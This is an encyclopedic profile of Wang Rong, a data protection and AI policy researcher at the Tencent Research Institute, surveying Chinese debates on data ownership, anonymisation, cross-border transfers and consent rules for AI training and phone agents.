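# Wang Rong (王融) of the Tencent Research Institute: career and writing on data and AI policy

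## Education, telecom policy research and the move to Tencent

Wang Rong (王融) is a Chinese specialist in data protection and AI policy at the Tencent Research Institute, the public policy and social research unit of the company that runs WeChat. Wang writes about who, if anyone, should own data, about anonymisation and sending data abroad, and sometimes about AI. Wang's most recent dated title is from 12 October 2023, when Wang spoke at a session of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. Digital Watch's *Rule of Law for Data Governance* (2023) lists Wang among the speakers as a "senior expert" from the institute. It is unclear whether Wang still holds that post at the end of 2026.

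Wang reportedly worked in telecom and internet policy research before joining Tencent. Wang's education, earlier employer and rank there, the year of the move and the exact Chinese titles at Tencent are unconfirmed. Wang's English title, "senior expert", usually means a specialist grade rather than a management post at a Chinese technology company, but companies use such titles loosely, so it is unclear whether Wang ran a team.

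### CAICT and state research on telecom policy

Much of the Chinese government's research on telecom and internet rules comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a public institution under the control of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates the telecom industry. It is less clear how much of CAICT's income comes from the state and how much from paid work such as testing and consulting.

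Fang Yu was director of CAICT's Internet Law Research Center in 2023. Fang and CAICT's deputy chief engineer, Xu Zhiyuan, spoke in the same Kyoto session as Wang. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, hosted the session. It also writes many of China's AI rules.

*大数据发展的产业困惑与法律应对* (roughly, "Big data: the industry's puzzles and the law's answers"), a set of slides by Li Haiying from December 2016, gives an idea of what a CAICT researcher on data law does. Li traced the data trade from collection through pooling, processing and analysis to sale, then asked which duties belong to whom. In Li's scheme, a data broker gathers large amounts of data, so it has to follow the rules on collecting and selling it. A company that builds a service on the data has to prove that the data came from a lawful source and follow the rules on use.

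Li also reviewed how Chinese law was then trying to define data. The first draft of the General Provisions of the Civil Law, the opening part of what became China's Civil Code, oddly listed "data information" among the things that intellectual property rights can cover. Legislators dropped the item before passing the General Provisions in March 2017. They left the protection of data to other laws and did not settle who owns data.

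In Kyoto, Xu explained China's rules on data exports to a foreign audience and presented them as the lawful and orderly policy of a country open to trade, according to the captions in IGF's *Open Forum #50 Rule of Law for Data Governance* (2023). A researcher at a state body can expect both to explain policies the government has already adopted, as Xu did there, and to work on problems lawmakers have not yet solved, as Li did.

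Sam Cai moved from the telecom academy, an older name for CAICT, to the Tencent Research Institute, so a researcher who took that route would not have been the only one.

### The Tencent Research Institute

The Tencent Research Institute describes itself as a "public strategy research unit of Tencent" in a description that Porchlight Books' *Caict* prints together with that of CAICT's Internet Law Research Center. It says its researchers draw on the company's products, practical experience and "huge data asset", and work with outside scholars through an open research platform. Its stated aim is the healthy and orderly development of the digital economy and society.

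The other jobs of the institute's dean, Jason Si, best show its place in the company. For a 2019 conference, Stanford Law School's *Dean, Tencent Research Institute* listed Si as both dean and director of public policy. The Family Online Safety Institute's undated profile, *Jason Si*, adds the posts of vice general legal counsel of Tencent and head of its public strategy research department. By July 2026 Si was a vice president of the company. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong law faculty's profile, *Jason 个人信息* (2026), he oversees all of Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology.

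The head of the institute has also held senior posts in Tencent's legal and public policy work. The institute is part of Tencent rather than an independent think tank with a corporate donor, and its researchers are Tencent employees.

The institute is also more academic than a lobbying office. Si holds a doctorate in law, edits a journal on the internet and supervises students at Peking University and Tsinghua University. Wang's colleague Jeff Jianfeng Cao, a senior research fellow, has similar outside posts. The World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao* lists a guest professorship in Shanghai, positions at two university research centres and a seat on the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Cao works on AI ethics, platform regulation and data protection, subjects close to Wang's.

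One article by the dean suggests that Tencent can shape the institute's research quite openly. Si (2024), in *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践*, wrote about trends in large AI models for the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with the institute as the only affiliation. The main example is Hunyuan, Tencent's own model, and in the abstract Si credits the company with a breakthrough. Nobody would read that as a neutral comparison of models. But this is one article by an executive about a product. An analysis of a foreign privacy law has less to do with selling Tencent's products, and a reader can check its account of the law against the text.

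But Tencent does have a stake in how legislators write data law, and it had one before the current statutes. When China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, a Tencent vice president complained that its finer details were still unclear (Lee and Meng, *China's new cybersecurity law lacks detail, says Tencent VP*, South China Morning Post). Vague rules are a problem for a company with hundreds of millions of users, because its lawyers have to guess what the regulator will accept. A researcher who can explain what a clause probably means and how other countries have handled the same problem is useful to such a company.

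The main difference between the two kinds of employer is probably the researcher's role in making rules. Researchers at CAICT write first for a ministry, typically about what rule the state should adopt and how to explain it. At Tencent, they work out how a rule made elsewhere will affect existing products, and may then argue publicly for a different reading or a better draft. Company researchers see more closely how firms handle data but lose some standing as disinterested voices. According to Digital Watch's machine-written summary, Wang spoke in Kyoto about Tencent's own privacy tools as well as the law.

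### The laws in Wang's field

Three Chinese statutes make up most of the legal background. The oldest is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature adopted on 7 November 2016 and which took effect in June 2017. It mainly protects networks against attack, intrusion and accident, but it also contains early rules on personal information and requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep certain data inside China. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised its penalties and added a provision on AI. The Data Security Law followed in September 2021. It covers both personal and non-personal data, and sorts data by how much harm a leak or misuse could do to the country. Hong Yanqing (2023), in *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* ("New developments in mainland data security and personal information protection"), quotes its definition of data security, which requires that data be effectively protected and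 lawfully used.

The third statute, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), matters most for Wang Rong's subject. It passed on 20 August 2021 and took effect on 1 November. In *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用* ("Highlights and application of the PIPL"), the civil law scholar Wang Liming describes it as China's first dedicated and comprehensive law on personal information. He notes that it changed the definition of personal information. The Civil Code's test was whether information could identify someone, while PIPL also covers information that merely relates to an identified or identifiable person. Wang Liming welcomes this because much of what companies collect online reveals no name, address or telephone number but can still greatly affect a person's life. A great deal of money depends on the law's distinction between anonymised and de-identified information. Anonymised information, which can no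 longer identify anyone and cannot be restored, falls outside the law. De-identified information remains covered because someone with additional data could still work out whose it is.

PIPL binds state bodies as well as companies. A company needs the user's consent to process personal information, or one of a short list of other grounds, such as a contract with the user or a legal duty. Some uses, including handling sensitive information and transferring data abroad, require separate consent, which the user gives for that use alone and not through the general terms. Serious violations can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

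In Kyoto, Xu set out three main routes for exporting data. Some exporters must pass a security assessment, depending on the kind and amount of data. Others can sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient, on terms written by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The third route is to get a certificate from a professional body that the regulator has approved.

Among foreign laws, Chinese specialists most often compare these rules with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted on 27 April 2016 and has applied since May 2018. PIPL resembles it in many places. Both laws give people rights to see, correct and delete their data, apply to companies abroad, and tie the largest fines to turnover. But the GDPR lets a company process data without consent when it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. PIPL has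 no such general ground, so Chinese platforms such as Tencent have to rely more heavily on consent or on their contracts with users.

Lawyers disagree on how close the resemblance is. According to Digital Watch's summary, Wang told the Kyoto session that PIPL was gaining recognition for its alignment with international standards. The Japanese lawyer Matsuo Takayuki, in *中国の個人情報保護法とデータ運用に関する法制度の論点* ("Issues in China's Personal Information Protection Law and the legal system for data"), distinguishes a European model that stresses privacy, an American one that stresses freedom of expression, and a Chinese one with strong state involvement and rules that keep data in the country. On this view, readers will misjudge PIPL unless they read it with the other two data laws and the National Security Law. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2022) is blunter, describing a move toward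 "an intrusive regime" for controlling data transfers abroad.

Both views have some merit because they rest on different parts of the system. A European lawyer would find PIPL's sections on consent and individual rights familiar, but not the security assessment. Although the GDPR also has standard contracts and certificates for transfers, it does not require a company to undergo a security review by a national internet regulator before the data can leave.

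## Writings on data ownership, anonymisation and transfers abroad

None of these three laws settles who owns data. *Discussion on the Legal Core Question of the Data Ownership* (Wang, 2015) proposed an answer with the data trade in mind. It came out in July 2015 in 大数据 ("Big Data"), an open-access journal from China InfoCom Media Group. The journal is not a law review, so Wang was probably writing for the data industry as much as for lawyers. The index entry lists the author as "Rong Wang", with no employer or Chinese characters. The subject closely fits Wang Rong of Tencent, but the name is common, so the match is likely but not certain.

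### Wang's proposal of 2015

Wang starts from the premise that trade needs clear property rights, and that there was still no agreement on who held them for data. Ownership is especially hard to settle for anonymised data, where a company records what people do and then removes everything that shows who they are. The result could belong to those people or to the company.

In a view Wang describes as exploratory, people own their original personal data, but a company that turns this raw data into a fully anonymous data set should have restricted ownership of that set.

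In Wang's view, when a shopping site records that a named customer bought face cream, the customer owns that record. If the site pools it with millions of others and removes every trace of who bought what, the site owns the pooled data, though with fewer powers than a car's owner has over the car. One attraction of this rule is that it gives the site a reason to anonymise, because it can then sell the data as its own. A worry is that the rule depends heavily on what "fully anonymous" means.

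A Chinese court soon heard a similar case. The shopping platform Taobao sold merchants a data product made from its users' browsing, searches, saved items and purchases. According to a Han Kun Law Offices note on the first-instance judgment, Taobao filtered and anonymised the raw records and presented them as trend lines, rankings and percentages. The defendant, Meijing, helped outsiders see the product by logging in remotely to the computers of people who had paid for it. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that Taobao had a lawful property interest in the product and that Meijing had breached commercial ethics.

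The ruling is close to what Wang Rong wanted for anonymous data, but the court based it on unfair competition law, which doesn't give a company ownership it can enforce against everyone. Lawyers disagree about how much the case decided. Han Kun treats it as confirming a property interest. Wang Liming, citing the appeal judgment, says the courts protected Taobao's labour without deciding whether the law should recognise a right in the product.

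The facts also count somewhat against Wang's premise. Taobao had paying subscribers before any court had ruled on what it owned, so unclear rights evidently don't prevent data trade, though they may well make it rarer or more expensive.

### Whether anyone should own data

The argument over data ownership was still going on eight years after Wang's article. In 2023 法学研究, a leading Chinese law review, published a long article arguing against assigning rights in data and, two issues later, another arguing for it, neither of which cites Wang.

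Zhou Hanhua (2023), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues against assigning rights in data in *数据确权的误区* ("Misconceptions about assigning rights in data"). He builds on a distinction that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must first agree on a price with its owner. Under a liability rule, they can take or damage it and pay afterwards, in an amount that someone else sets. Property rules suit houses and cars, while liability rules suit pollution and road accidents, because nobody can bargain in advance with every driver who might hit them.

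Zhou thinks data belongs in the same category as accidents. Many parties produce, combine and reuse the same data at the same time, and it is often unclear where one party's data ends and another's begins. A self-driving car can generate one to five terabytes an hour and still need data from others to drive safely. Negotiating with everyone involved would cost too much. Zhou argues that even if legislators created an ownership right, the courts could enforce it only through compensation, and that Chinese law already protects data better than compensation alone would. Courts in Zhejiang province decided ten civil cases on data interests between 2016 and the first half of 2021, and found unfair competition in nine. Criminal law also covers hacking and the theft of personal information.

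These two claims are in tension. Zhou says that Chinese law already protects some data as strongly as a property rule would. If so, the nature of data can't rule out such protection. The narrower argument that a new ownership right might add little is still reasonable, because the strong protection already comes from consent rules, security duties and criminal law.

Zhou's other argument, which doesn't depend on this, is that giving several parties different rights over the same data, as most Chinese proposals do, would leave the data underused. In 1998 Michael Heller described how a resource is underused when too many people can each veto its use. He called this the tragedy of the anticommons, the reverse of the overgrazing of a common pasture. Overlapping patents are the standard example, and Zhou expects the problem to be worse with data.

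This objection does not much weaken Wang's case for the anonymous pool, which Wang gives to one company, but it is a bigger problem for the other half of the proposal. If every customer owns their line in the shopping records, a site that wants to use the records in identifiable form has to deal with millions of owners. Consent rules already cause some of this trouble, and ownership could add disputes over payment and resale. Zhou writes in a footnote that public anonymised data is probably the only kind that fits the tragedy of the commons, and refers readers to Jane Yakowitz for the argument that property is the wrong way to protect anonymised data.

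Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权* ("How to assign rights in data"), takes the opposite view. His main argument is that records of shopping or taxi rides are worth little until a company spends money and effort collecting and organising them, and that companies will invest less if anyone can take the result. He adds that unfair competition law helps only against business rivals, and that it leaves judges to decide whether a defendant took a free ride on someone else's property without first knowing whether there was any.

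Wang Liming therefore wants to separate the sources of data from its processors. On a review site such as Dianping, the company running the platform is the processor and would hold a property right in the collection of reviews as a whole. It could keep, use, earn from and dispose of the data, and could demand that others stop interfering. Diners and restaurants are sources, and neither gets a share in the whole collection. Diners keep their rights over personal information, which take priority over the platform's property right. Restaurants can look up, copy and correct what they supplied. A restaurant or shop that builds its own system for processing the data can also become a processor.

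The property right would have limits. People could make small-scale use of data for research or daily life without permission, and competition law could force a dominant company to deal with others. Wang Liming avoids the word "ownership" because Chinese lawyers associate it with nearly complete control over a physical thing. Wang Rong uses the word, but her "restricted ownership" may amount to a similar right.

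Wang Rong makes people the owners of their raw personal data. Wang Liming disagrees, saying that ordinary users have done no extra work to produce the information they leave behind, that nobody could calculate each user's share of a collection, and that the law on personal information already protects them. Zhang Xinbao (2023), in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* ("Allocating data rights under a structural separation of property rights"), divides the rights even more sharply, giving the property interest in personal data to the processor that put in the labour and leaving the individual a personality interest, the kind of right that protects dignity and privacy.

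Recent work is closer to Wang's view. In *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系* ("On the rights and duties between data sources and data processors"), Shen Weixing (2025) proposes letting sources hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data they create or generate by their actions, and also obtain or transfer a copy from the processor. Shen would let several parties hold the same data in parallel, which makes the choice between person and company that Wang faced in 2015 less stark. Zhou would presumably object that this creates another anticommons.

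China opened a big data exchange in Guiyang in 2015, the year of Wang Rong's article, and many cities copied it. Trade on these exchanges has been small and of low quality, but this doesn't settle the disagreement between Zhou and Wang Liming. Wang Liming would blame the lack of data rights. Zhou blames the business model, arguing that data loses most of its value when separated from the service that produces it. Zhou also points out that Microsoft closed two of its data marketplaces in 2017. But American law didn't recognise data ownership either, so the Microsoft example fits both explanations.

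The European Union offers a better test of whether unclear ownership hurts companies. In 2017 the European Commission considered a "data producer's right" over non-personal data, to encourage investment and trade. Industry was among those that objected, and the EU turned to rules on access and sharing instead. If unclear ownership were badly hurting companies, more of them would probably have welcomed the right. This supports Zhou's view only moderately, because companies that already control data in practice need legal title less.

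Wang Liming seems to have the stronger argument in one situation, when a bank lends money against a data set or a buyer pays for an exclusive licence. The bank or buyer would want to know that the borrower or seller hasn't already promised the same data to someone else. A public register could help, and a register needs a defined right to record. Zhou accepts that property rules might work for a packaged data product sold apart from its original service, but replies that companies sold such products without a new right long before anyone talked about big data.

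Chinese policy hasn't really settled this debate. In December 2022 the party leadership and the government issued a document known as the "Data Twenty", after its twenty articles. It replaces the idea of a single owner with separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to run a business with data products. Zhou reads all three as rights of use and says the theoretical debate can now stop. Wang Liming reads them as the outline of a property right and wants legislators to complete it. The document is a policy, not a statute, so a court can't settle the disagreement by applying it.

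### What counts as anonymous

Wang's rule needs a clear moment at which personal data becomes anonymous, because that is when ownership passes to the company. The same moment later mattered under PIPL, which excludes anonymised information from its scope, but companies have hardly ever relied on that exclusion. Xu Ke (2024), who doesn't cite Wang either, explains why in *复活僵尸法条* ("Reviving a zombie clause"). Companies fear that their methods will fail the legal test, or that passing it will leave the data useless. Regulators fear that companies will use anonymisation to escape supervision, and users suspect that their data isn't really anonymised.

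If the shopping site replaces each customer's name with a code but keeps the list linking codes to names, it can still identify its customers, so for the site the data is only de-identified. It then sends the coded records, without the list, to an advertising company. Xu would consider the records anonymous for that company if it couldn't identify anyone by means that are lawful, technically realistic and not absurdly expensive. An industry guide on internet advertising in China takes the same approach.

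The answer changes if the advertising company has its own delivery records, because it might work out who bought the face cream by matching times and items. In a similar case in 2022, the Italian data protection authority acted against the use of Google Analytics, which had masked the last part of users' internet addresses. Masking left 256 possible addresses for each user, but the authority found that Google could still identify users from the other information it held about them.

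PIPL's second test is that nobody can restore the original information. Xu thinks legislators took it from Japanese law rather than from the GDPR, which usually requires anonymisation to be irreversible. Suppose the site has deleted each customer's sex and someone guesses from the cosmetics that the buyer is a woman. Xu doesn't count this as restoring the data, because the guess relies on a statistical pattern and doesn't reverse the method of anonymisation. Xu calls such guesses harmless. That seems fair for cosmetics but less so for purchases that suggest a pregnancy or an illness, at least if the guesser can link the record to someone.

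The site could also publish statistics instead of individual records. Here Xu recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's record can hardly affect the result. Let x be the site's database and y the same database with a single record changed. A publishing method M satisfies the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] / Pr[M(y) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and choosing it means deciding how much risk is acceptable. At ε = 0 the two databases look identical from outside, but then nobody can learn anything about the shoppers from the published figures. Xu says specialists generally consider 1 ideal. If a snooper knows every other customer's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that one particular customer bought lipstick, the published figures can raise that estimate to at most about 73% with ε = 1,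 or about 95% with ε = 3.

When the site wants to share detailed records with a particular partner, Xu prefers a sealed computing environment. Both parties put in coded data, cut its links to anything outside and take out only approved results. Xu judges each stage separately. The data going in is still personal information and needs a legal basis, but it can count as anonymous while it is inside. The results are anonymous only if they aren't aimed at individuals, which would allow a general sales forecast but not a personal recommendation.

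These points complicate Wang's dividing line. If "fully anonymous" means no risk at all, hardly any useful data set qualifies and companies almost never become owners. If it means an acceptable risk, as Xu proposes, the same table can be personal data at the shopping site and anonymous at the advertising company, and it is unclear whether the customers would then own one copy and a company the other. If someone later publishes new data that makes the customers identifiable, ownership might have to return to them. Regulators can work with a status that depends on who holds the data and when, but property is much harder to buy, sell or borrow against if its ownership depends on those things.

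Qi Yingcheng (2021), in *我国个人信息匿名化规则的检视与替代选择* ("China's anonymisation rule: a review and an alternative"), would drop the sharp line between personal and anonymised information. Because information can be more or less identifying, Qi proposes duties that vary with the degree. Anonymised information would still be covered by the law, as low-grade personal information. This accounts for the remaining risk better than a yes-or-no test, but it would remove the point at which the transfer in Wang's proposal takes place.

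Xu keeps the line between personal and anonymous data and tries to make it usable. If a company adopted an approved method, its data would be presumed anonymous. A regulator or court could overturn this if the method failed, but normally wouldn't penalise the company for what it had already done while relying on the presumption. The company wouldn't need its users' consent to anonymise their data, but it would have to tell them before and after doing so, and again before passing the data on. It would also have to assess the risks of some later uses, such as publication.

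The clause still lacks an official standard for anonymisation. According to Xu, a draft national guide required the risk of re-identification to be close to zero, which could leave the clause as unused as before. Beijing's market regulator has since worked on a local standard, *数据匿名化处理技术要求* ("Technical requirements for data anonymisation"), with a consultation draft dated May 2025.

### Transfers abroad

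Wang's writing on data transfers abroad is harder to identify. In November 2024 the Tencent Research Institute published an article on new approaches in China's rules for sending data abroad, *因时制宜,面向未来* (roughly, "Suited to the times, facing the future"). The institute's web page lists no author, so there is no good reason to credit the article to Wang.

If the shopping site's data set really is anonymous, PIPL's conditions for sending personal information abroad don't apply to it, but the Data Security Law does, because it covers non-personal data. In *自由与安全* ("Freedom and security"), Xu Ke (2021) read the draft of that law as making free movement of data the basic principle and security the limit on it. For exports, Xu's strictest condition is that China keep control of "important data", the category whose leak or misuse could do serious public harm. Other data only has to meet a looser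 requirement of trustworthiness. A company could therefore own an anonymised data set under Wang's theory and still not be free to send it abroad.

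## Writing and public speaking on AI policy

Companies that train and run AI systems face questions Wang had already worked on for years, such as when a user has really consented and what counts as anonymous. Wang's two documented public appearances, in 2018 and 2023, were both on data protection and barely touched on AI. No signed article by Wang about AI is confirmed, though Wang may well have written on the subject. Wang's views on China's 2023 rules for generative AI, the EU's AI Act and a single Chinese AI law are also unconfirmed.

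### The Peking University–Stanford conference of 2018

Peking University and Stanford University planned to hold their seventh conference on internet law and public policy in Shenzhen on 3 December 2018, with Tencent as sponsor. The advance programme, Tencent Research Institute's *2018第七届北大-斯坦福互联网法律与公共政策研讨会* (2018), lists Wang as a speaker on the first panel, about data protection and cybersecurity. It also lists Zhou Hanhua, who later argued in writing against assigning rights in data, and Andrew Grotto, a Stanford fellow who had worked on cybersecurity policy in the White House under Obama and Trump, on that panel.

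The next panel was about AI, with driverless cars, medical AI and ethical principles on its agenda. Jason Si, the institute's dean, spoke for the institute.

Wang's panel had five questions to discuss. Two were about the effects of foreign laws, the GDPR and the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Another was how to protect individuals and national security while encouraging companies to share data. The last two were about competition, and they matter most for later arguments over AI. If a regulator makes a social network open its users' contact lists to rival apps, the rivals can grow faster, but the people on those lists never agreed to it. Facebook had once let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of people that way. Since that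 scandal, a platform that shuts out a rival can say it is protecting privacy, and outsiders often can't tell whether that is the real reason.

The programme doesn't record what Wang said, but it includes a short biography. According to the biography, Wang had been deputy director of the internet law centre at CAICT, had led several ministry-level research projects, and had published six books, some of them co-written, and more than 50 papers and articles. It lists Wang's recent research topics as personal information law, network and information security law, and competition over data, but not AI.

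No official source confirms an advisory or drafting role for Wang, and leading a ministry-level research project is different from drafting a law. Wang's biography in the programme mentions no such role, though it is only a few lines long. According to his biography in the same programme, Zhou headed the working group that drafted China's regulations on open government information and took part in making the Cybersecurity Law.

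### The Kyoto session of 2023

Five years later, Wang spoke at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, in the second half of the Cyberspace Administration of China's session. Fang Yu, who by then ran what seems to be Wang's old centre at CAICT, opened that half.

Wang's most debatable claim there was that platform companies such as Tencent stand to benefit from PIPL's strict provisions. Judging by Digital Watch's summary, Wang's reasoning was that Tencent had already built the tools it needed to comply. Wang named Linxi, a Tencent privacy platform, and three techniques: federated learning, trusted computing and secure multi-party computation. Wang also said Tencent wanted to give users more control and let them make informed choices about their data.

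Federated learning is the closest Wang's documented remarks come to AI, because it is a way of training a model without pooling the data. Suppose two banks want to build a fraud detector together but can't show each other their customers' records. A coordinator sends both banks the same starting model. Each bank trains it on its own records and sends back only the model's new numerical settings, w₁ from the first bank and w₂ from the second. The coordinator then averages them, giving more weight to the bank with more records:

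w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records. If the first bank has three million and the second has one million, the first bank's settings count three times as much. The coordinator sends the average back to both banks, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together while keeping their own figures secret. If three companies want to know their total fraud losses, each can split its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keep one and send one to each of the others. Each company then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. These sums add up to the total losses, but no company has seen another's figure. Trusted computing runs the calculation in a protected part of a computer, where even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to see the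 data.

All three techniques mainly protect data from other companies and do little to limit what Tencent can do with the data it already has, which is what many of its users would worry about. Federated learning isn't fully secure either, since researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that participants send back. The user controls Wang described address Tencent's own use of data better, but how well they work depends on whether people find and understand them.

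If strict rules help Tencent, one reason may be that they protect it from competition, since a company with hundreds of lawyers and engineers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up can. Another may be that people share data more willingly when the law punishes misuse, which would help small companies too. Both effects are probably real, and Wang's remarks don't distinguish between them.

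Alibaba's representative, Zheng Junfang, discussed AI in the session, describing the company's research on large language models since 2019 and its new system for reviewing ethical risks. China's measures on generative AI had taken effect only two months earlier, but Digital Watch reports no comment from Wang on them. Wang's favourable account of PIPL is weak evidence of what Wang thinks of its costs, because a Tencent employee was unlikely to criticise the regulator at its own session, in front of a foreign audience.

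### Training models on users' conversations

Chinese technology companies push back against their regulators. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, the political scientist Jeff Ding calls this "just part of the job" for a policy strategist or compliance manager. He cites a report that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data for a national credit scoring scheme.

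The generative AI measures are another of Ding's examples. The April 2023 draft required developers to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no company could guarantee for billions of pages of text. The final version only required them to take effective measures to improve the data in these respects. A later security standard was also loosened. Its first version required developers to keep a blacklist of sources they couldn't train on, and later drafts dropped this requirement. Ding sees a contest between companies and the state in these changes. Regulators may also have realized on their own that they couldn't enforce the stricter wording.

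The latest dispute is about consent to train AI models on users' conversations. Under the existing security standard, a company can train on conversations with a companion chatbot by default, as long as users can switch this off within four clicks of the main screen. On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services, the category that includes companion chatbots. Unless another law allowed it, Article 15 of the draft would forbid companies to train on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information without separate consent, so the data of users who did nothing would be excluded.

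Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm, objected that good training data is already scarce and that developers need users' reactions to improve their models. He showed readers the opt-out page of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and asked whether they would agree if the same request appeared as soon as they opened the app.

Chen evidently expects most people to refuse. That is a good reason to think the rule would be expensive for developers, but it is also the best argument for the rule. If most users would say no if asked, the default setting gives the company permission they never meant to give. Developers have a better argument about data quality. The minority who agree may differ from everyone else, and a model trained only on their data could be worse at talking to people who are more private or more distressed. A company could reduce this problem by paying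 volunteers or asking for consent to use particular conversations.

Wang's remarks in Kyoto about informed choices fit separate consent better than a switch four clicks away. The 2015 proposal on data ownership also suggests that the company should ask first, at least for conversations it hasn't fully anonymised. But Wang made both statements before the draft existed, so neither is a position on it. The rules took effect in July 2026, and their consent clause may differ from the draft's. Ding and Chen had both expected significant changes.

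### The case for a single AI law

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which Chinese regulators write a separate set of rules for each technology, use or risk as it appears. China has no general AI law like the EU's, but these rules supplement general statutes such as PIPL, and technical standards fill in the details. The main attraction is speed, because when companion chatbots became popular, the regulator could write rules for them without revisiting its decisions about other AI systems.

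The consent dispute shows a weakness of this approach. Under the December draft, a company with both an office assistant and a companion chatbot would need separate consent to train on the companion's conversations but could still rely on an opt-out for the assistant's. Yet people also discuss private matters, such as a divorce, with ordinary assistants. Users' protection would depend on how a service was classified, and companies would have a reason to describe their products as assistants. A single law could set one consent rule for all training, though that rule might be too strict for some uses and too loose for others.

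The government has recently shown more interest in a general AI law. On 12 March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, told reporters that the state would speed up research on AI legislation that year, according to Trivium China's *China to speed up efforts on AI regulation* (2026). In July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, called for faster progress on an AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI newsletter. Even without such a law, the Cyberspace Administration of China acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse, according to the same newsletter.

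### AI agents that read the screen

The conflict between privacy and competition discussed on Wang's 2018 panel came up again in December 2025, this time involving Tencent. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with an AI agent, also called Doubao, built into its operating system. The agent can see whatever is on the screen and tap it as the owner would. According to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026), many of China's biggest apps blocked the phone within days, including Tencent's WeChat. WeChat's stated reason was that the phone had triggered the app's high-risk security controls.

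Suppose a phone's owner asks the agent to book a table for a dinner discussed with a friend on WeChat. The agent opens the chat to find the date, then books the table in a restaurant app. The owner has agreed to this, but the friend whose messages the agent read has not. Banks worried that they couldn't tell whether the customer or the agent was pressing the buttons.

A Chinese research institute found good evidence of the privacy problem when it tested six smartphones with AI agents. The agents could use accessibility functions, designed for people with disabilities, to read the whole screen, including chat logs and bank card passwords, without notifying the user. Some phones switched these functions off after each task, but others left them on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

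Tencent also had a commercial reason to block the phone. If an agent does people's booking and shopping for them, they spend less time in WeChat, and the company that makes the agent learns what they want. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had taken a bite out of "someone else's cake". Some weeks earlier, WeChat users had reported that Tencent seemed to be stopping Huawei's assistant from starting calls. That block, if it happened, is harder to explain as a way to stop an agent from reading private chats.

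Alipay, which also blocked the phone, has tried giving agents narrower access through its Zhixiabao portal, which lets them use particular functions, such as ordering food. An agent ordering this way doesn't need to see the rest of the screen, which removes much of the privacy problem. But the app's owner still decides which agents to let in, so it could favour its own. Better consent wouldn't solve that either. The data law scholar Wang Yuan proposes consent that users can adjust as an agent's task changes, and warns that too many pop-up boxes would make it useless.

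Wang Rong listed competition over data as a research topic in 2018, and in April 2020 the Tencent Research Institute posted a study of data competition rules on its English research page without naming an author. Neither is evidence of what Wang thinks about the Doubao phone. Any comment from Wang would also come from an employee of Tencent, which blocked the phone.

### Severe risks and the institute's other AI work

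The records of the two conferences don't connect Wang with loss of control, the risk that people could no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system, or with other catastrophic risks. The institute has published on such risks, however. Its English page from 2020 lists an unsigned article called *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, along with another on whether AI treats people fairly.

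Wang's silence may reflect how the institute divides its work. Jeff Jianfeng Cao was a research fellow there from 2015 to 2026, and the Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao* lists AI safety and governance among his main subjects. He is now an associate professor of law at Shenzhen University, so the Tencent institute has lost one of its specialists in the field.

On 26 May 2026 the institute and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty held a forum on living with AI for more than 300 guests. According to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026), Jason Si and the University of Pennsylvania's Christopher Yoo gave the keynote speeches, on how AI is changing the workplace. It is unconfirmed whether Wang took part in the forum or has ever spoken at the World Internet Conference or the World AI Conference, two large annual events in China.
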